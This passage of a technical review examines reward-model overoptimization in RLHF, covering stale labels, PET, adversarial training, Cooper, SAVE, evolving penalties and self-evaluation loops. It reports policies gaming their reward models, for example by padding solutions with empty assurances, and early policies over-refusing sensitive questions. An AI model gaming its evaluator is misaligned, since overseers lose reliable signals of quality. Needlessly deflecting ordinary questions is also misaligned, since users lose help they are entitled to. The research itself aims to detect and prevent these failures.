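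Frequent labelling alone didn't make RL stable. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, even though the reward model kept receiving labels on current responses. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal. They tuned each method separately by trial and error, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the data source.

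An advantage of iterative training over ordinary DPO may not come entirely from fresh responses. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found in controlled experiments that using an explicit reward model accounts for a substantial part of the gap between offline and iterative training.

The best evidence on how quickly labels go out of date comes from Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), whose *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of Meta's chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on a growing pool of human comparisons and tested each one on earlier and later batches. The table gives accuracy on comparisons of responses to logged conversations.

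| Training data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model was about 72% to 74% accurate on the newest batch in its training data, but only 56% to 62% accurate on the next batch, if there was one. Adding that next batch to the training data restored accuracy on it without noticeably reducing accuracy on older batches. When annotators chatted with the models themselves, accuracy on the next batch was even lower, between 50% and 55%.

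Users' conversations and the product's features changed between batches along with the policy, and the compared responses came from a pool of models and from rewriting prompts. The drop in accuracy therefore can't be attributed entirely to the policy. Nie and colleagues also did not train a reward model on the latest batch alone, so their results show that pooling works but not that it beats exact matching.

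Fresh data didn't prevent overoptimization either. The reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%, while the one trained on internal traffic did so in only 43.7%. In a test with real users, the depth of engagement fell by 2.9% and its breadth hardly changed. The team then began keeping these win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. Engagement rose again in later versions, though it is an imperfect measure of what users want.

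In a separate test, Nie and colleagues found that RL with prompts from the latest model's conversations led to 10.6% higher engagement depth than RL with prompts from earlier models' conversations. That result concerns the prompts used to train the policy, not the responses used to train the reward model.

### What the labels cost

Lambert says the two main challenges with preference data are that it is costly and complex to collect, and that it needs to be collected on the current model's responses. The second challenge makes the first worse, because people can't label a model's responses until that model exists.

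Ziegler and colleagues found it especially difficult to collect labels continuously. A bug in labelling, reward modelling or RL could stop the whole run, and by the time they identified an unreliable labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. They recommended collecting labels in batches, with the reward model frozen during each round of RL.

Pooling adds little to the cost when labels are the main expense. All three of Wolf's data regimes needed 4,000 labels over four rounds, so discarding old labels saved only computation. With pooling, the four reward models trained on a total of 10,000 pairs instead of 4,000. The experiment needed little computation at this scale, with the full four-round pipeline taking about 35 hours per seed on a single Nvidia A100.

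Small simulations also leave out some difficulties of real labelling, because a gold model applies the same standard in every round, while people tire, disagree and use shortcuts. In the summarization experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, policies trained with fresh labels learned to copy whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. The researchers suspected that labellers were mainly checking for copying, which is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. More labels from the same people would have reinforced the copying.

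The labelling instructions can also leave gaps in fresh data. When Bai and colleagues collected conversations about harmful requests, they explored the models' weaknesses by asking people to choose the more harmful response. The data showed what to avoid but contained few thoughtful replies after the first turn of a conversation. Early policies learned to give exaggerated answers to any remotely sensitive question, for example by recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by using more prompts about ordinary helpfulness during RL, and proposed asking people to choose the best response instead.

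## Can the reward model be trained against the optimizer without new human labels?

Several methods train the reward model on the optimizer's responses without new human labels. They label the responses using a fixed assumption, a second reward model, an answer checker, the reward model's own scores or another language model. This gives the reward model relevant training data, but it benefits only if the labels are right.

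### A game between the reward model and best-of-n

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune a reward model to give low scores to the responses an optimizer would choose, unless existing human comparisons support high ones. They call the method pessimistic reward fine-tuning, or PET. It is a game in which the policy maximizes its score and the reward model minimizes it:

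min over r, max over π: V_r(π) − V_r(π_ref) + β · L(r).

V_r(π) is the average score that reward model r gives to the responses of policy π. The reference policy π_ref is a model fine-tuned on demonstrations, and L(r) is the usual loss on the human comparisons. β is the weight on that loss, not a KL penalty coefficient. Subtracting the reference policy's score prevents the reward model from improving its objective by lowering every score equally.

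Games of this kind are usually unstable to train, because the policy has to chase a changing reward model. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only best-of-n policies. For any set of candidates, no selection rule earns a higher score from r than picking the candidate that r scores highest. The policy's best move is therefore always best-of-n with the current reward model, which needs no training. Each step of PET works as follows:

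1. Draw n responses from the base policy and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Draw one response from the reference policy.
3. Adjust the reward model to shrink the winner's lead over the reference response while keeping the loss on the human comparisons low.

This matches the reward model's training responses to best-of-n exactly and renews the match at every step. But nobody judges the winners, so PET treats every winner's lead as exaggerated, and only the old comparisons limit how far it lowers their scores. This correctly lowers the score of a flawed response that scored high, but it also lowers the score of an excellent response of a kind that the dataset lacks.

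Xu and colleagues proved that if the model class contains the true reward function, best-of-n with the resulting model does nearly as well as any other best-of-n policy the dataset covers. The guarantee is weak in practice. With scores between −5 and 5 and 100,000 comparisons, the bound on the shortfall exceeds 70 at 95% confidence, although the shortfall can't exceed 10.

They tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, with Pythia-1B as both policy and reward model. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the best-of-n summary to a human-written one.

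| Reward model | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |
| Ordinary | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |

(The paper's caption names IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, but the numbers match its summarization results.)

PET apparently made the reward model better at choosing among ordinary candidates. Its advantage was 9.8 points at n = 16 and only 2.6 at n = 128, but it should grow with n if PET worked by preventing overoptimization. The ordinary model's results were still improving at n = 128, so the test never reached the point where true quality falls.

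### Did the robustness carry over to RL?

Xu and colleagues also ran PPO against both reward models, with and without a KL penalty. The PET model had trained only against best-of-n.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | KL (nats) | Without KL penalty | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |

Without the penalty, PPO against the ordinary model left the policy far below the 25.6% it scored before RL. With the PET model, the policy reached 40.8%, even though it moved 114 nats from its starting point, compared with about 3 for best-of-64.

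This counts against a strict version of the matching hypothesis, because training against best-of-n also protected the reward model under RL, where the benefit was much larger than under best-of-n. Both optimizers may exploit the same flaws, in which case lowering the scores of outputs that exploit a flaw removes the incentive for both. Matching could still help, since nobody trained a reward model against PPO in the same way, and such a model might have done better still.

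The practical gain was also small, since the ordinary model did almost as well once PPO had a KL penalty. Over two random seeds, PET without a penalty averaged 41.4% (standard error 0.6 points), and the ordinary model with a penalty averaged 40.5% (standard error 0.3 points). In direct comparisons, the judge preferred the PET policy's summaries 57.2% of the time. On IMDB, where the task is to continue a film review positively, PET with PPO scored 98.3 in one run, but it averaged 96.1 over two seeds (standard error 2.2), close to DPO's 95.0.

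### An adversary that looks for disagreement

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for exploits more directly. They use RL to train an adversary whose only purpose is to find responses that one reward model overrates. When a response scores above the base policy's average under the target model r₁, the adversary earns

r₁ − λ·r₂,

where r₂ is a second reward model and λ is usually above 1. The adversary therefore looks for responses that r₁ likes and r₂ strongly dislikes. The researchers keep those with unusually large disagreement, pair each with an above-average response from the base policy, and mark the adversary's response as the rejected one. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, retrain the reward model from scratch and repeat. After two rounds, the attack stopped working.

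The labeling method treats strong disagreement as a sign of low quality. Bukharin and colleagues found, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, that this assumption held only in extreme cases. The correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.70 for the adversary's responses but −0.05 for the base policy's.

The adversary found failures that ordinary RL mostly missed. An attack counted as successful if the target model overrated the response and the gold model ranked it below a base response. In simulation, the adversary produced a successful attack for every test prompt. Only 7.6% of responses from ordinary RL were successful attacks, even after three times as many training steps as gave the best policy.

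With the retrained reward models, RLHF could run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. The adversary that generated the training data had a different objective from the later policy, so here too the benefit did not depend on an exact match between the data and the optimizer. But the method is unlikely to find an exploit that both reward models overrate, because the adversary gets little reward for it.

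### Labels from an answer checker

The reward model can also keep learning while RL runs. In mathematics, reference answers make automatic labels possible, and Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, use them to update both models together. Their reward model reads a question, its reference answer and a response, and scores whether the response is correct. Each training step has four parts:

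1. The policy writes 16 responses to each question, and GRPO updates the policy using the reward model's scores.
2. A rule-based checker finds responses whose final answer matches the reference, and the method picks one of them at random as the preferred response.
3. An assistant language model rewrites that response so that it reaches a wrong answer, which the checker confirms.
4. The reward model trains on the resulting pair.

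The checker is right 96% of the time when it accepts an answer, but it accepts only 63% of correct answers because many have unexpected formats. Cooper uses the checker only where it is reliable and scores all other responses with the reward model. The table shows average accuracy on five math benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Checker alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
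| Fixed reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The paper's five separate scores for Qwen with the fixed reward model average 29.2%, so the collapse was apparently worse than the 38.9% it reports.)

During RL against the fixed model, the training reward jumped to nearly 1 as accuracy collapsed. With Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5. The reward model's accuracy on a standard test stayed near 89.7% throughout Cooper's training, even though the updates protected it from an exploit that the test didn't detect. *EvoRS* (2026) argues more generally that accuracy on a fixed distribution does not ensure that a reward stays informative as the policy changes.

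Cooper is only partial evidence for matching, because just one response in each pair comes from the policy. The assistant writes the wrong answers, so the reward model never trains on the policy's own exploits as negative examples. Frequent updates may have helped simply by changing the reward model's mistakes before the policy could exploit them for long. Using the checker alone as the reward came within about half a point of Cooper, so correct labels could provide most of the improvement over the fixed model without any reward model.

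### Labels from the reward model's own scores

In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) train the reward model during RL without outside labels. Their method, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model, called a value head, which predicts the average score of the current policy's responses to a prompt and uses it as an anchor. The policy writes 16 responses, and SAVE treats those that score above the anchor as good and those below as bad. Training pushes the scores of good responses further above the anchor and those of bad responses further below it. The policy then learns from the updated scores. At first SAVE ignores any response within 1.1 points of the anchor, but it relaxes this filter and drops it halfway through training.

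Wang and colleagues started from a public reward model that averaged 76.0% on six benchmarks. The table shows the average after further training, with Qwen3-4B as the policy.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| More training on existing preference pairs | 76.4% |
| Highest- and lowest-scoring response as a pair | 76.1% |
| The group's actual average score as the anchor | 68.6% |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.5% |
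| SAVE | 77.3% |

Letting the policy change during training added 0.8 points, and about two-thirds of that came from a single benchmark, JudgeBench. With a different RL algorithm, GSPO, SAVE averaged 76.5%, no better than with a frozen policy. These results are weak evidence that the reward model benefits from keeping up with the policy as it changes.

The poor result with the group's actual average is surprising, because SAVE trains its value head to predict that average. A likely explanation is that some responses always fall below an exact average, even when all 16 are good. In one example from the paper, two correct answers scored 7.469 and 7.719 while the anchor was 5.375, so SAVE treated both as good. SAVE seems to depend on the value head predicting the average imperfectly.

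Policies improved somewhat on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. The length-corrected win rate was 51.7% with ordinary GRPO, 53.3% with SAVE, and 54.2% for a new policy trained against the finished reward model. These scores were measured after training and don't track how true quality changes as optimization increases, so they don't show whether the reward model had become harder to exploit.

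SAVE can also reinforce a reward model's error. Suppose eight of 16 responses contain an exploit and score 6, while the other eight are sound and score 3. With an anchor of 4.5, SAVE treats all the exploits as good and widens the score gap. Wang and colleagues argue that RL helps the reward model by exposing its errors, but their proof assumes that the training loss rises when those errors grow. That loss is computed only from the reward model's own outputs, so in this example it would be the same if the exploits were the better responses.

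### Penalties for newly found exploits

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the reward model alone and correct its scores during RL. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses along with their scores. It looks for undesirable behavior that the reward model seems to favor, and can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every response against the list, and the policy receives

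r(x, y) − 0.5 · (number of penalties triggered).

A penalty is removed from the list when the sampled responses stop triggering it. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen policy for 200 steps on clinical counselling and on creative writing, and measured quality with outside benchmarks.

| | Reward model alone | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling (1 to 6), best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
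| Counselling, steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Writing (0 to 100), best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Writing, steps 150–200 | 56.0 | 60.8 |

When the policy was trained on the reward model alone, its reward kept rising while its scores on both benchmarks fell. Eventually, about 60% of its counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The language model GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the benchmarks, but two other judges who rated the same counselling conversations also favored the penalized policy late in training, by 0.46 and 0.64 points.

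The method reacts only after an exploit has spread. Each sample contains two responses to each of 16 prompts, and a new penalty requires examples of the exploit from at least two of those prompts. If an exploit occurs in 1% of responses regardless of the prompt, about 4% of samples meet this condition, compared with about 84% if it occurs in 10% of responses.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 pairs from responses generated during RL. In each pair, the preferred response triggered no penalties and the other triggered at least one. They added these pairs to the 30,000 in the original training set and trained a new reward model. Its test accuracy was 78.6%, against 78.5% for the original. RL against the new model again improved performance on the counselling benchmark at first and then made it worse, mostly through exploits that had not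 appeared before.

Training on the optimizer's own responses therefore changed which exploits the policy found but did not make the reward model safe to optimize. Part of the reason may be that the researchers required preferred responses to score above the 75th percentile under the old reward model. Some of those responses may have contained exploits that were not yet on the list, and the new model would then have learned to reward them. The researchers also retrained only once, and even the four rounds in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues reduced overoptimization without ending it.

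### Can the policy and its evaluator share an error?

The five methods differ in which responses they use and, more importantly, in how they decide whether those responses are good.

| Method | Responses used | What decides their quality |
|---|---|---|
| PET | Best-of-n winners and reference responses | An assumption that winners are overrated, limited by old human labels |
| Adversarial training | An RL adversary's output and base responses | Disagreement between two reward models |
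| Cooper | The policy's correct answers and altered copies | Reference answers |
| SAVE | The current policy's responses | The reward model's own scores |
| Evolving penalties | The current policy's responses | Two other language models |

Matching the training responses to the policy's output does not correct wrong labels, and it can make them more harmful. An exploit that is common in the policy's output is also common in the matched data, where every mistaken label strengthens it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other without outside information can settle on shared shortcuts. Majority voting carries the same risk. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes giving a reward of 1 to every response that matches the group's most common answer, which reinforces agreement whether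 or not that answer is correct. The synthetic labels that Lang and colleagues derived from agreement among samples have the same weakness.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) shows how such a loop can fail. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved grade-school mathematics problems and also judged its own solutions. Its reward was the log probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching RL with the true answers. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions had filled with empty assurances, such as claims that the stated answer was the only logical conclusion.

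Adding evaluators did not prevent the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of the policy itself and three frozen models from other families, and the policy still found wrong solutions that most of the evaluators accepted. Other methods that rely on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, including adversarial training and evolving penalties, could fail the same way.

The survey recommends either grounding the loop in human preferences or making the evaluator compete against the policy. Competition directs training toward likely exploits, but it doesn't identify which high-scoring responses are bad, so PET and adversarial training have to assume which ones are. SAVE has the weakest protection because, although its reward model starts from earlier preference data and changes slowly, nothing outside the loop corrects it.

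A small amount of outside information may be enough. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the true answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer training. With 1%, it declined only slightly.

The logarithmic reward may explain why so few answers were needed. If an exploit raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99, the reward increases by about 0.1. If an evaluator given the true answer assigns a wrong solution a probability of 0.0001, the reward drops by about 9. One such problem in a hundred can therefore cancel most of what the exploit gains on the others. An ordinary reward model would probably need a larger share of correct labels, because human preferences are noisy, unlike mathematics answers, which are either right or wrong, and because the usual Bradley-Terry reward has no comparable penalty for a confident mistake.
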